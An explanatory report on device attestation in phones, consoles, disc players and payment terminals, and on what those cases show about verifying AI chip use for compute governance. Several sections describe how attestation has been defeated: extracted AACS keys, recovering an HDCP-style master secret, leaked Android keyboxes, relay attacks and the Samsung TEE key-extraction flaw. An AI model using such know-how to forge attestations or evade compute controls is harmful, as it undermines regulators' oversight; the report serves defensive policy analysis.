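# Device attestation tied to user accounts: what phones, game consoles and payment terminals show about verifying AI chip use

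## What device attestation is and why AI governance looks to it

Device attestation lets a machine prove to a remote server what hardware it is and what software it is running. The proof is a signed statement, also called an attestation. Phones produce attestations for banking apps. Game consoles, video players and payment terminals use variants of this technique. Many of the companies behind these systems also tie each device to a customer's or merchant's account. Since 2024, several policy researchers have proposed something similar for AI chips, the data-center processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use to train and run AI models.

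A customer signing in to her bank from a new phone shows how it works. She sees a password field and perhaps a fingerprint prompt. Behind them, the bank's app has asked the phone to create two matching cryptographic keys: a private key, which stays in a protected part of the phone's chip and signs messages, and a public key, with which anyone can check those signatures. Before the bank lets that private key act for the customer, it wants to know that the key really does sit in protected hardware, in a phone whose software nobody has altered. On an Android phone, going by Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the exchange runs roughly like this:

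1. The bank's server sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The phone's protected hardware draws up a statement containing the challenge, the new public key and a report on the software that the phone started with. The report can include a measurement, a short fingerprint computed from the code, which comes out different if anyone changes the code.
3. The hardware signs the statement with its attestation key, a secret inside the device that exists to sign attestations.
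4. The server checks the signature by following the certificate chain, a series of signatures that links the phone's key to a root certificate published by the platform owner, here Google.
5. The server looks up every certificate in the chain on Google's revocation list, which names the keys that Google has stopped trusting.
6. The server compares the statement with what it expects (the same challenge, acceptable software) and accepts the phone, refuses it or asks the customer for more proof.

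Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes a similar sequence for iPhones, in which the signed statement covers the app's identity.

Without the challenge, an attacker could record one good answer from an honest phone and send it again from another machine. The challenge prevents this because it is a number the server has just made up, which nobody could have signed earlier. But a fresh signature can cover old values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general model of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force. A device may measure its software at start-up, store the result and sign it only when a server asks. Its condition can also change right after it answers. The bank therefore learns that the phone started clean and signed recently, but must trust that it stayed clean in between.

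Google warns developers to run attestation checks on a separate server, because a compromised phone could falsify the result of a check it ran on itself.

The bank and the phone are one of many cases in which one party holds something of value and cannot inspect the other party's machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the examples of a hospital system that withholds patient records from any machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device has passed attestation.

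### The parts and their names

A series of checks starts from the root of trust, a component that the server has to trust without evidence because nothing beneath it can measure it. The manufacturer vouches for this component, which is usually something hard to change, such as code in read-only memory. Most modern devices then go through secure boot, a start-up process in which each piece of code checks the signature of the next before running it. In the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, the hardware-protected root checks the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), the bootloader checks the boot partition, and the checks continue through the rest of the system.

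Secure boot keeps altered code from running, but on its own it gives a distant server no information, so attestation adds measurement. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The server then receives facts about both the bootloader and the kernel. The design works only if the bootloader cannot rewrite what the read-only memory recorded about it, since an altered bootloader could otherwise hide the alteration.

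The word "root" has three meanings here. The root of trust is inside the device, while the root certificate, at the top of the certificate chain, belongs to the maker or platform owner. Rooting a phone means gaining full control over its operating system despite the maker's restrictions, which on iPhones is called jailbreaking.

The attestation key must be somewhere the phone's ordinary software cannot reach, even after someone has rooted the phone. It is often stored in a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps keys and sensitive code isolated from the main operating system. Birkholz and colleagues rank the options from weakest to strongest: isolation by the operating system, a trusted execution environment, and specialized hardware that can resist someone who opens the chip or disturbs its power supply.

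An attestation key has to stay hidden from the device's own user, unlike a password, which protects the user from strangers. Birkholz and colleagues name the owner of a mobile phone as a common case. The owner has physical access to the phone for as long as he likes, and if he extracts the key, he can sign whatever he wants with it, including statements about phones that do not exist.

Most Android devices that launched with versions older than 7.0 have no hardware attestation. Google explains that their software instead signs certificates with a key published in Android's source code. These certificates have the same form as real ones but prove nothing about the hardware, because anyone can read the key. A server can tell the two apart only by checking which root certificate the chain leads to.

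The verifier is the server that checks an attestation and decides whether to accept it. Birkholz and colleagues split this into two roles, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence and a "relying party" that acts on the result. One company can fill both, as the bank does above. When two companies split the roles, the device may get a signed verdict from the verifier and present it to the relying party, as a traveler shows a passport. Alternatively, the relying party may forward the device's evidence to the verifier, as an employer orders a background check. In both arrangements, a bank acting as the relying party must trust the verifier's judgment as well as the phone.

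### Genuine hardware, unmodified software, the right person

According to Google, a valid chain means that the key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure" and has the properties that the certificate lists. Even when all the checks succeed, they don't establish on their own that the customer is at the other end. That conclusion depends on three separate claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

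The attestation key and the certificate chain are the evidence that the hardware is genuine. That evidence fails if the key leaks, because software can then imitate a device that doesn't exist.

Attestation relies on secure boot and measurement to show that a device's software is unmodified. A rooted phone can still have a genuine chip and produce a valid signature, even though someone other than its maker controls the operating system. A good attestation will report this if the change was there at start-up, but may miss it if an attacker took control afterwards. The app needs a separate check, because a modified copy can send a server requests that look valid. Apple's developer session *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) gives falsified quiz submissions and cheats injected into games as examples, and lists checking for genuine hardware and detecting a modified app as separate protections.

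No chip can directly measure who is using a device. The server infers it through account binding, which means recording that a particular attested device belongs to, or acts for, a particular account. Apple tells developers to store the public key from a successful attestation with the user's account and to check that no other user already has it. The phone then signs later requests with the matching private key, together with a counter that has to rise each time, so the bank can tell that the same phone has come back.

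Evidence that the same customer has come back depends on what the phone did before it signed. In FIDO, a widely used standard for logging in without a password, the device checks the fingerprint or PIN and the server never sees either. The server relies on the device to report that the check succeeded, so if the claims about the device's hardware or software are false, the server can't rely on the claim about the person either. But the claims about the device can be true when the wrong person is using it. If a thief has the phone and its PIN, or the customer lends it to her brother, every signature stays valid. Signatures also stay valid in a relay, in which an attacker passes the verifier's challenge to a different, genuine device and returns its answer.

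Birkholz and colleagues note that a firm checking laptops before letting them onto its network will want to admit only the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given make. A manufacturer's endorsement doesn't show which laptops the firm owns, so the firm needs its own list. Account binding is such a list, and it is only as reliable as the identity check at enrollment. If a bank opened an account on a forged identity card, each later attestation will correctly confirm that the phone is the enrolled one, even though it belongs to the forger.

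### Why AI governance took an interest

Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of AI chips, so a government that knows who is using thousands of chips knows roughly who could be building such a model. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that a firm barred from buying the chips could still rent them through a cloud service, and that US cloud providers had no duty at the time to verify who their customers were. They proposed adopting know-your-customer (KYC) rules from banking, which require a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. Cloud providers suit this role because they bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much each customer uses, and because they can cut off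 a rental at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds usage logs tied to individual identities and a bar on large amounts of computing power, or compute, for unverified users. By November 2026 KYC had entered US export rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department expects chip exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers run on their customers.

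Cloud KYC relies largely on documents, though, and people can forge documents or obtain real ones that prove little. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars to set up online, while uncovering it can take investigators years. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data center there for inspectors to see, and then sent them on to China. The CNAS estimate and the smuggling case both concern buying chips, but a shell company can rent them just as easily. A signed statement from the chip might provide evidence, which paperwork cannot, that a particular genuine chip running known software did a certain amount of work under a certain account. *Hardware-Level Governance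 of AI Compute* (2026) lists this kind of attestation among the ways a regulator could confirm claims about compute use without necessarily seeing the developer's model, and concludes that a version fit for governance still needs research and development. Even a perfect version would verify only the chip and its software, so it would not expose a false name accepted at sign-up.

Proposals of this kind often cite consumer devices as evidence that the technology already works. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which argued for building governance mechanisms into AI chips, noted that such mechanisms already keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone. It also noted that many multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in personal computers, to prevent cheating, and that Google remotely verifies the chips in its own data centers. The think tank repeated these examples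 eleven months later in its paper on the chip supply chain and called Apple's Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security module, "highly reliable".

The examples show that companies can build these mechanisms and ship them in ordinary products, but the mechanisms differ. The iPhone blocks unapproved software itself and need not report to anyone, whereas an anti-cheat system has to convince a game company's server. Google's case most closely resembles an AI data center, but it is also the easiest, because Google owns the machines, guards the building and wants accurate reports. A gamer who cheats has physical control of the machine and wants it to give a false report. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model in someone else's hands. An AI chip in a commercial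 cloud falls between these cases. The customer never touches it, but the operator does, and the operator may be honest, careless or colluding with the customer.

CNAS acknowledged in its January 2024 report that companies do not usually build commercial versions of the technology to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the physical security of current devices held by operators who are neither trusted nor inspected. Phones, consoles and payment terminals have spent years in the possession of people with a reason to break them. Their value as a precedent for AI chips depends on which attackers they have withstood and how well.

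## Deciding who the attacker is and what counts as success

In the early 2000s, banks protected customers' PINs with the IBM 4758, a small computer in a shielded case that could sense anyone cutting into it. Ross Anderson and his students spent five years trying to break it and never found a way through the hardware, as he recounts in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. But he and a colleague, Mike Bond, found that the banking software most owners ran on the module would leak PINs or keys to a programmer with access to the computer it served. Whether the 4758 had been hacked therefore depended on whether the question covered only the hardware or also the software, and a bank would need to know both answers.

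A clean security record can also mislead, because it may only mean that few capable people have attacked the system. Smartcards are the small chips in SIM and bank cards. Phone companies began using them widely in the late 1980s, and Anderson reports that customers would not pay for serious security until about 1995. Until satellite television arrived, the cards had few capable attackers, since someone who broke his own SIM card could only charge calls to his own account. In 1993 a satellite broadcaster encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up from Britain. Viewers in some countries could not legally buy it, and students began looking for flaws in the cards. Pirates openly sold forged cards in countries that had not yet banned them.

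### Five measures of a break

Five measures allow a fairer comparison between phones, consoles, video players and payment terminals:

- How many years passed between the device going on sale and the first public break. A long wait counts for more if people were trying throughout. Even then the true figure may be shorter, because an attacker who profits from a flaw has reason to keep quiet about it.
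- Whether the attack takes physical work on each device. Opening a device costs time and parts and ruins some units, whereas an attack in software costs almost nothing to repeat.
- Whether the maker can patch the flaw. An update can usually fix software, but nobody can rewrite code in read-only memory. An owner who benefits from the flaw will also refuse the update unless something forces him to take it. CNAS therefore proposed a security module that would stop an AI chip from running on out-of-date firmware, the software built into the hardware.
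- Whether the verifier can revoke the affected devices' keys. This works only if it can tell broken devices from sound ones.
- What share of the devices the attack reaches. Many pay-television cards carried the same secret key, so one compromised card let pirates make any number of forgeries. A thief who breaks a bank card can empty only that customer's account.

Pay television also shows how a maker can recover from an attack. A broadcaster could send a command that switched genuine cards to reserve keys, which cut off viewers with forged cards until the pirates repeated their attack. The cards were also cheap enough to replace. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker can't simply mail out a new one.

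The worst result on these measures is a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of a type with little extra effort. Bruce Schneier's *Class Breaks* (2016) explains the idea with door locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let him make a card that opens every room. He can also put the method into software and pass it to people with no skill.

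### When an attack pays

A formula can express the difference between the burglar and the hotel thief. An attacker pays a fixed cost F once, to find a flaw and develop the attack. He then pays a cost v for each device, covering labor, parts and ruined units, and gains a value V from each device he controls. With n devices, his profit is n(V − v) − F. If V is higher than v, the attack is profitable once n exceeds F/(V − v). If v is higher than V, he loses money on every device, so the attack is never profitable.

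The figures in this table are illustrative and do not estimate the cost of any real attack.

| | Game console | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Value per device, V | $200 | $30,000 |
| Cost per device, v | $50 | $5,000 |
| Devices needed to break even | 3,334 | 200 |
| Devices needed if v is near zero | 2,500 | 167 |
| Profit on 10,000 devices | $1 million | $245 million |
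| Profit on 10,000 devices if v is near zero | $1.5 million | $295 million |

The attack on the AI chip costs ten times as much to develop, but it breaks even after 200 chips, while the console attacker needs thousands of customers. The smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company bought twelve times the break-even number. A defense that makes piracy unprofitable on a console could therefore fail on an AI chip even if breaking it cost ten times as much. Microsoft's designers also weighed an attack's cost against its payoff when they set the Xbox One's security aims, but they were protecting a much less valuable target.

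A class break lowers the break-even number by only a quarter for the console and a sixth for the chip. Its larger effect is that nobody has to touch the chips, so the attacker no longer needs a workforce. Without a class break, if altering a chip takes one technician a day, altering 10,000 chips takes 40 technicians a working year, and any of them could reveal the operation. Later attackers may also avoid the fixed cost by copying the method, which would make even one device worth attacking.

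Patching and revocation reduce V. If a chip earns $30,000 evenly over five years and the verifier revokes it after six months, the attacker collects $3,000. That is less than the $5,000 he spent altering it, so a physical attack loses money on every chip. A class break could still be profitable, but the attacker would need 1,667 chips to break even instead of 167.

These sums assume that the attacker wants a profit. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers attackers who might accept a loss. He proposes circuits that would stop an AI chip from working unless it kept receiving fresh licenses, and he counts the circuits as successful if they prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. His main attacker is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. The harder case is a state openly trying to unlock chips in its possession.

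With V and v as in the table, a fixed cost of $250 million would mean an attacker needed 10,000 chips to break even, and a billion-dollar project could afford that. Raising v gives better protection. Above $30,000 a chip, nobody makes a profit at any scale. At $100,000 a chip, a billion dollars would not cover 10,000 chips, even for an attacker willing to lose money. Petrie aims to raise v by scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the computing circuits beside them. He estimates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Samar Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that circuits so small leave enough room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals needed, and notes that nobody has built the design or tested it against physical attack.

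In Petrie's main design, chips only check licenses, which requires the authorizer's public key, so they hold no secret worth stealing. Attestation can't share this advantage because the chip must hold a secret attestation key to sign with. If an attacker can use a key taken from one chip to sign attestations for others, the physical work on that chip becomes part of F, and v falls toward zero.

### Who the attacker is

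In 1991 IBM ranked attackers by skill and money as "clever outsiders", "knowledgeable insiders" and "funded organizations". Anderson considers this ranking somewhat dated. Outsiders now rent the kind of equipment that only funded organizations once had, in one case for about a hundred dollars an hour, and university teams can do work that used to require a national laboratory.

CNAS instead based the defenses a chip needs on whether its setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. An adversary here is anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a rule. Google checking its own servers is close to the minimal case. A cloud company that wants to hide a customer's computing, but would lose its business if a regulator found out, would act covertly. A buyer of smuggled chips can attack them openly if the exporting country's courts can't reach the buyer.

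A covert adversary's decision to cheat depends partly on the chance of getting caught. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking data centers whose owners distrust one another, treats covert adversaries as the realistic case for an international agreement, because members who cheat will want to stay hidden. It uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In the table, 10,000 altered chips bring $245 million. The penalty must therefore exceed $490 million if an inspector has a 50% chance of discovering them, or $2.45 billion if the chance is 10%.

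Governments may gain far more from cheating than the chips' commercial value. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the incentive to cheat on an agreement restricting dangerous AI as extreme, especially for a country that believes the others are cheating. A penalty that deters a cloud company might not deter that country.

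Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do, and sets a different standard for states than for everyone else:

| Attacker | Likely attacks | What the defense must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm avoiding fees or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in license checks | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded non-state group in a permissive country | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
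| State with its own semiconductor laboratories | Taking apart and altering individual chips; tampering during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that someone can find later |

The CNAS settings describe how openly an attacker behaves, while Ansari's tiers describe his resources, and a precedent should be rated on both. A console owner can attack openly because the console is in his living room, but he usually has a small budget. A state that has signed a treaty has a very large budget but must work in secret. If a console's security has held up for years against its owners, that is therefore good evidence about open attacks by people with small budgets, but much weaker evidence about what a government laboratory could do to an AI chip.

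Ansari thinks that secure boot and signed firmware, which high-end AI chips already have in some form, can in principle defend against commercial firms. But these features were designed to isolate cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect a chip from physical attack.

### Evidence of tampering, and who looks for it

It would be very hard to make a chip that no state could open, and Ansari argues that AI governance doesn't need one. A state laboratory can defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips, one by one, is economically implausible. He therefore proposes tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves marks that show afterwards. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency combines accounts of declared material with site visits, cameras, environmental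 samples and satellite images. These checks don't make diversion impossible, but a state that cheats runs a serious risk of exposure.

A tamper-responsive device erases its secrets when someone opens it. This protects the key without an inspector, but ordinary handling can also trigger the erasure. Anderson mentions security modules that react to extreme cold, which an aircraft hold can reach, and says that some modules his group bought online did not work when they arrived. Data-center operators would be reluctant to accept that risk for chips worth $30,000 each. CNAS recommended tamper-evident chips as a promising and relatively feasible next step, sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. It recommended tamper-proof chips later, to reduce the need for inspections.

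The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, set a higher standard. Its proposed hardware would check compliance on the spot, removing the need for chip registries, location tracking or "even human inspections". This would be much less intrusive for countries, but verification would depend entirely on the hardware. According to Ansari, later work on the same idea acknowledged that fully automatic checking was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

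Tamper evidence makes the hardware problem easier because inspectors can do part of the work, but they first need to know where the chips are. Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips and has altered 200 of them, the break-even number in the table. An inspector who examines 100 chips at random has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the marks are always visible. If the 200 chips are in a building that the country never declared, the chance is zero. In its paper on the chip supply chain, CNAS (2024) pointed out that exporters and Commerce Department officials could not reliably know who held AI chips after export. Radioactivity can help nuclear inspectors find undeclared material, but a smuggled chip gives off nothing that a border detector could pick up.

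Inspectors also need permission to enter, as the IAEA does from the states it inspects. Tamper evidence therefore works far better against a covert adversary, who has to appear compliant, than against an open one, who can refuse entry. Even a cooperative country would need repeated visits, which are labor-intensive, and any tampering between visits would go undetected until the next one.

Someone also has to recognize the marks of tampering. Banks used to send a guard to watch the engineers who serviced their security modules, expecting him to notice any cutting or drilling. In Anderson's experience, a minimum-wage guard could not tell a repair from an attack. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires guarding and inspection and does not rely on seals or signing keys alone.

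Tamper evidence can't reveal a weakness that was there from the start. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would carry. In the formula's terms, this is a class break with a high F and a v near zero. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to compare them with it. MIRI considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments to monitor agreements.

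Consumer devices can't show whether the inspection standard would work, because nobody visits homes to look for opened consoles or phones. Manufacturers had to rely on the device itself, starting with the key inside it, and on what a server could detect remotely.

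## Giving each device a key and keeping it secret

A manufacturer can put the same attestation key in every device, give each production batch its own key, or give each device its own. A thief who copies a key can forge attestations under any of these schemes, but the schemes differ in how hard the forgeries are to distinguish from genuine attestations and in how many honest owners lose access when the verifier revokes the key.

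Suppose a manufacturer sells a million phones and a thief copies the key from one of them:

| | One secret for all phones | One key per 100,000 phones | One key per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest phones that hold the stolen key | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Owners cut off by revoking it | All of them | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| 5,000 phones present the key in one day | Normal | Normal | Someone has copied it |

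If every phone has its own key, a verifier that keeps records will notice when two phones use the same one. A thief therefore has to steal roughly one key for each phone he wants to imitate. In the earlier formula for an attacker's profit, this moves the cost of stealing a key from F to v.

### One secret for all devices

AACS, the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, doesn't use attestation, but it also depends on secret keys. Manufacturers put keys into licensed players, and a disc plays only on a player with a valid key. In early 2007 attackers extracted keys from software players on computers. According to TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers*, they obtained keys for several titles in January and published them, and another key appeared online in February. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) reported that the extracted keys could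 decrypt every disc sold up to then.

The licensing body, AACS LA, could have blacklisted the keys immediately, but the affected programs would then have stopped playing discs for law-abiding customers too, so it replaced the keys first. It told customers to get new keys through an online update, and noted that manufacturers could see whether customers had updated before new discs carried the blacklist. Its license also promised manufacturers 90 days' notice. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the first discs to blacklist the leaked keys were due on May 22, about three months after the February leak. Customers who got them early confirmed that the old keys had stopped working. But on May 17 a company in Antigua updated its copying software to handle the new discs, apparently with another extracted key.

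Each round took the defenders three months because they had to wait for honest customers to update, while the attackers needed only one new key from any player that protected its keys badly. The blacklist also protected only new releases, because nobody could change discs already sold. An attestation server does better here because it can check a current revocation list each time a device contacts it.

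A manufacturer can avoid putting the same secret in every device by calculating each device's key from a master secret that it keeps to itself. The original version of HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, uses a design of this kind. The design lets two licensed devices agree on a key without contacting a server.

A much smaller version shows how. Suppose the master secret is three numbers, a = 3, b = 5 and c = 2. Each device has a public code (x, y) and receives two secret numbers, ax + by and bx + cy. A player with the code (1, 2) gets 13 and 9, and a screen with the code (3, 1) gets 14 and 17. The two devices exchange codes, and each multiplies each of its secret numbers by the matching number in the other's code and adds the results. The player computes 3 × 13 + 1 × 9 = 48. The screen computes 1 × 14 + 2 × 17 = 48. They share the key 48, which an eavesdropper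 who saw only the codes can't calculate.

A thief who opens only the player learns two numbers, too few to work out the three in the master secret. If he also opens the screen, he can solve a + 2b = 13 and 3a + b = 14 to get a = 3 and b = 5, and then find c. He can then calculate working secrets for any code, including codes that belong to no real device. Revocation no longer helps, because he can always pick a code that isn't on the list. The manufacturer would have to change the master secret, which would cut off every legitimate device.

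Real systems use many more numbers, so a thief has to open more devices. But the number of devices he needs depends on the size of the master secret and stays the same however many the manufacturer sells.

Streaming services commonly rely on Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, which grade devices by how well they protect their keys. Widevine's highest level, L1, requires a device to decrypt and process video inside a trusted execution environment, while a device at the lowest level, L3, does both outside one. PlayReady similarly distinguishes software protection (SL2000) from hardware protection (SL3000). The license server, which issues the key for each film, can limit weaker devices to lower picture quality. A thief who extracts a key from a software-only player, usually the cheapest kind to attack, then gets only a lower-quality copy. This grading lowers V for the devices where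 v is lowest.

### One key for 100,000 phones

If each phone signed with its own permanent key, any two apps could compare certificates and work out that they were on the same phone. To protect users' privacy, Android's rules require manufacturers to share each attestation key among enough phones that it can't serve as an identifier. Unplugged's *Keys and credentials*, a copy of those rules, suggests sharing one key across a model until production exceeds 100,000 units, after which the manufacturer may use a new key for each 100,000.

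This reason for sharing keys is much weaker for AI chips because, under the governance proposals, a regulator should be able to tell one chip from another.

Since Android 8.0, manufacturers have had to install a batch key that Google supplies (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). The key existed outside the phones before it was installed, so its secrecy depended on every factory and supplier that handled it.

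*Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a developer of software for checking attestations, explains how these keys could leak. Many manufacturers stored the key as a file on the phone, encrypted so that only that phone's protected hardware could read it, which made a copied file useless on its own. But the tools for setting up phones also had a test mode that accepted unencrypted keys. If a manufacturer or supplier used unencrypted keys in phones for sale, anyone who obtained the file could use the key on another device. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keys, but A-SIT Plus says fully automated checks are impractical, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' own assurances.

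Some manufacturers exposed the keys more directly. *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026), from Guardsquare, a company that sells protection for mobile apps, describes manufacturers publishing both a firmware package that contained attestation keys and the means to unlock it. An attacker can exploit this kind of leak at almost no cost and without handling any of the phones the keys were meant for.

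According to Guardsquare, the other common source of leaks is flaws in trusted execution environments, which take much more skill to find. The manufacturer can patch the flaw, but anyone who has already copied a key will still have it.

### What a flaw in Samsung's phones did to attestation

A trusted execution environment can fail without revealing its batch key. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) analyzed the one that protects keys on Samsung's Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21 phones, covering 26 firmware versions. Samsung's protected software created keys for apps, encrypted them and gave the encrypted copies to Android to store. A flaw in the encryption allowed an attacker who controlled Android to recover the app keys.

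Samsung had improved the encryption by the S10, but it left an older method in the code that an attacker could make the phone use. The S8 was not affected. The researchers estimated that about 100 million phones were vulnerable.

This was a class break by the measures used earlier. An attacker needed control of Android but didn't have to open the phone. The researchers point out that others had already gained such control remotely without changing the start-up state that an attestation reports. The separate tamper-resistant security module in the S20 and S21 did not help because it shared the flawed design.

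The researchers extracted keys that belonged to apps. Samsung's attestation keys stayed secret, but attestation still failed to do what a bank would want. In one demonstration, the researchers enrolled a Galaxy S10 with a login server. The server accepted the phone's attestation, which was accurate because the phone's protected hardware had created the new login key. The researchers then extracted that key and used it in a modified app to log in without the user's confirmation. An attacker could have done the same from a different device. Every signature was genuine, and there was no leaked attestation key to revoke.

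A stricter server would not have caught this, because Android attestations recorded the date of the phone's latest security patch but not which encryption method protected the key. The newest Samsung phones supported both the safe and the unsafe method at the same patch level. Shakevsky and colleagues recommend adding the method to the attestation so that servers can refuse keys with weak protection. They also blame Samsung's unpublished design, which outsiders had to reconstruct before they could check it. They note that Huawei's protected software had a worse problem, since it relied on fixed keys written into the code.

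Samsung took about three months to issue a patch after each report. The researchers reported the S9 flaw in May 2021, and Samsung released a patch in August. They reported the problem in the newer models in July, and Samsung released that patch in October.

### How Google revokes a key, and how long it takes

Android certificates used to contain a web address where a server could check whether Google had revoked them. Google found this system too inflexible and replaced it in 2019 with a single public revocation list. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. An entry can also give a reason: the key or the authority that issued it was compromised, the key was replaced, or the phone's software has a flaw. A server that doesn't check the list will accept a leaked key while its certificates remain valid.

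Google finds leaked keys by analyzing the attestations that phones send, by searching social media and other public sites, and through security researchers. Batch keys allow only crude checks for reuse. Guardsquare notes that a key issued to one manufacturer's phones should never appear on another's, but a thief who imitates the right model can hide among up to 100,000 genuine phones.

Revoking a batch key harms the owners of the phones that share it. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* warned that they could lose access to protected content and perhaps to Google Pay, and that only the manufacturer could fix their phones. If each owner lost $50 in repairs and inconvenience, an invented figure, revoking a key shared by 100,000 phones would cost their owners $5 million. Revocation would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that. Google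 says that the scale of the impact affects how quickly it revokes a key, and that it usually waits if the phones can securely receive new ones. Sharing a key among more phones therefore tends to give a thief more time to use it.

Published estimates of the delay differ partly because they start counting at different moments:

- Google says it typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, and occasionally takes longer.
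- A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys traded openly often last from a few days to a couple of weeks once their use becomes visible at scale. It treats these reports as anecdotal.
- Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* claims that the company sees criminals using leaked keys two months earlier "on average". Licel sells this information to banks and publishes no data to support the figure.

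These three estimates could all be correct, because criminals might use a key for two months before Google discovers it, and Google might then revoke it within days. None of them measures the time from theft to revocation, and the least visible keys may last longest. An attacker can keep a stolen key on one machine and relay other phones' challenges to it, so the key itself never circulates. Some sellers advertise keys that they say will work for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to doubt these claims.

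The delay matters a lot when the device is valuable. The AI chip in the earlier example earns $30,000 over five years, or $500 a month. Suppose an attacker spends $5 million to steal a shared key and can then forge an attestation for each extra chip at almost no cost. If the key works for two months, the attacker needs 5,000 chips to break even. If it works for two weeks, the attacker needs about 22,000. Quick revocation can make the theft unprofitable for a smuggler with a few thousand chips, but only if someone notices that the stolen key is being used.

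A-SIT Plus thinks that leaked Android keys have surprisingly little effect on the security of most services. A criminal who wants to defraud thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and the equipment to use them, and phishing is often cheaper. Leaked keys are most useful to people who want to use their own modified phone with an app that refuses such phones.

### One key per phone

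Google's newer system, Remote Key Provisioning, stops putting attestation keys into phones at the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gave two reasons for the change: manufacturers would no longer have to look after secret keys, and phones would be able to recover after a compromise. The process works as follows:

1. In the factory, the phone's protected hardware generates its own pair of keys. The private key never leaves the hardware.
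2. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google. Anyone who steals the uploaded list gets nothing that can sign an attestation.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the protected hardware creates a fresh set of attestation keys. It sends Google a request for certificates, which it signs with the private key from step 1.
4. Google's server checks that the request comes from a registered phone and returns the certificates.
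5. Android gives each app a different attestation key with its own certificate.
6. The phone repeats the request when it runs out of keys or when the certificates expire, generally after no more than two months.

The system protects privacy by changing keys often and giving apps different ones, so many phones don't need to share a key. Google also separates its servers, so the server that identifies the phone never receives the attestation keys. Bires says this prevents Google from tracing an attestation key back to the phone that requested it.

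Because the short-lived keys expire, a thief who copies one can use it for about two months at most, even if nobody notices the theft. If Google learns that a certain version of the phone's software is unsafe, it can refuse new certificates to phones running that version until their owners update. Revoking a factory key, by contrast, cuts off phones that may have nothing wrong with them. Google says it can now limit a revocation to a single phone.

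A thief who stole a phone's permanent private key could keep requesting certificates as that phone. To steal the key, he would have to break into the phone's protected hardware, and he would get only one phone's identity. If he then requested certificates for thousands of forged phones, the requests would be noticeable because, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, each certificate chain includes the approximate number of certificates that Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days. A bank's server can treat a count far above average as a sign of abuse.

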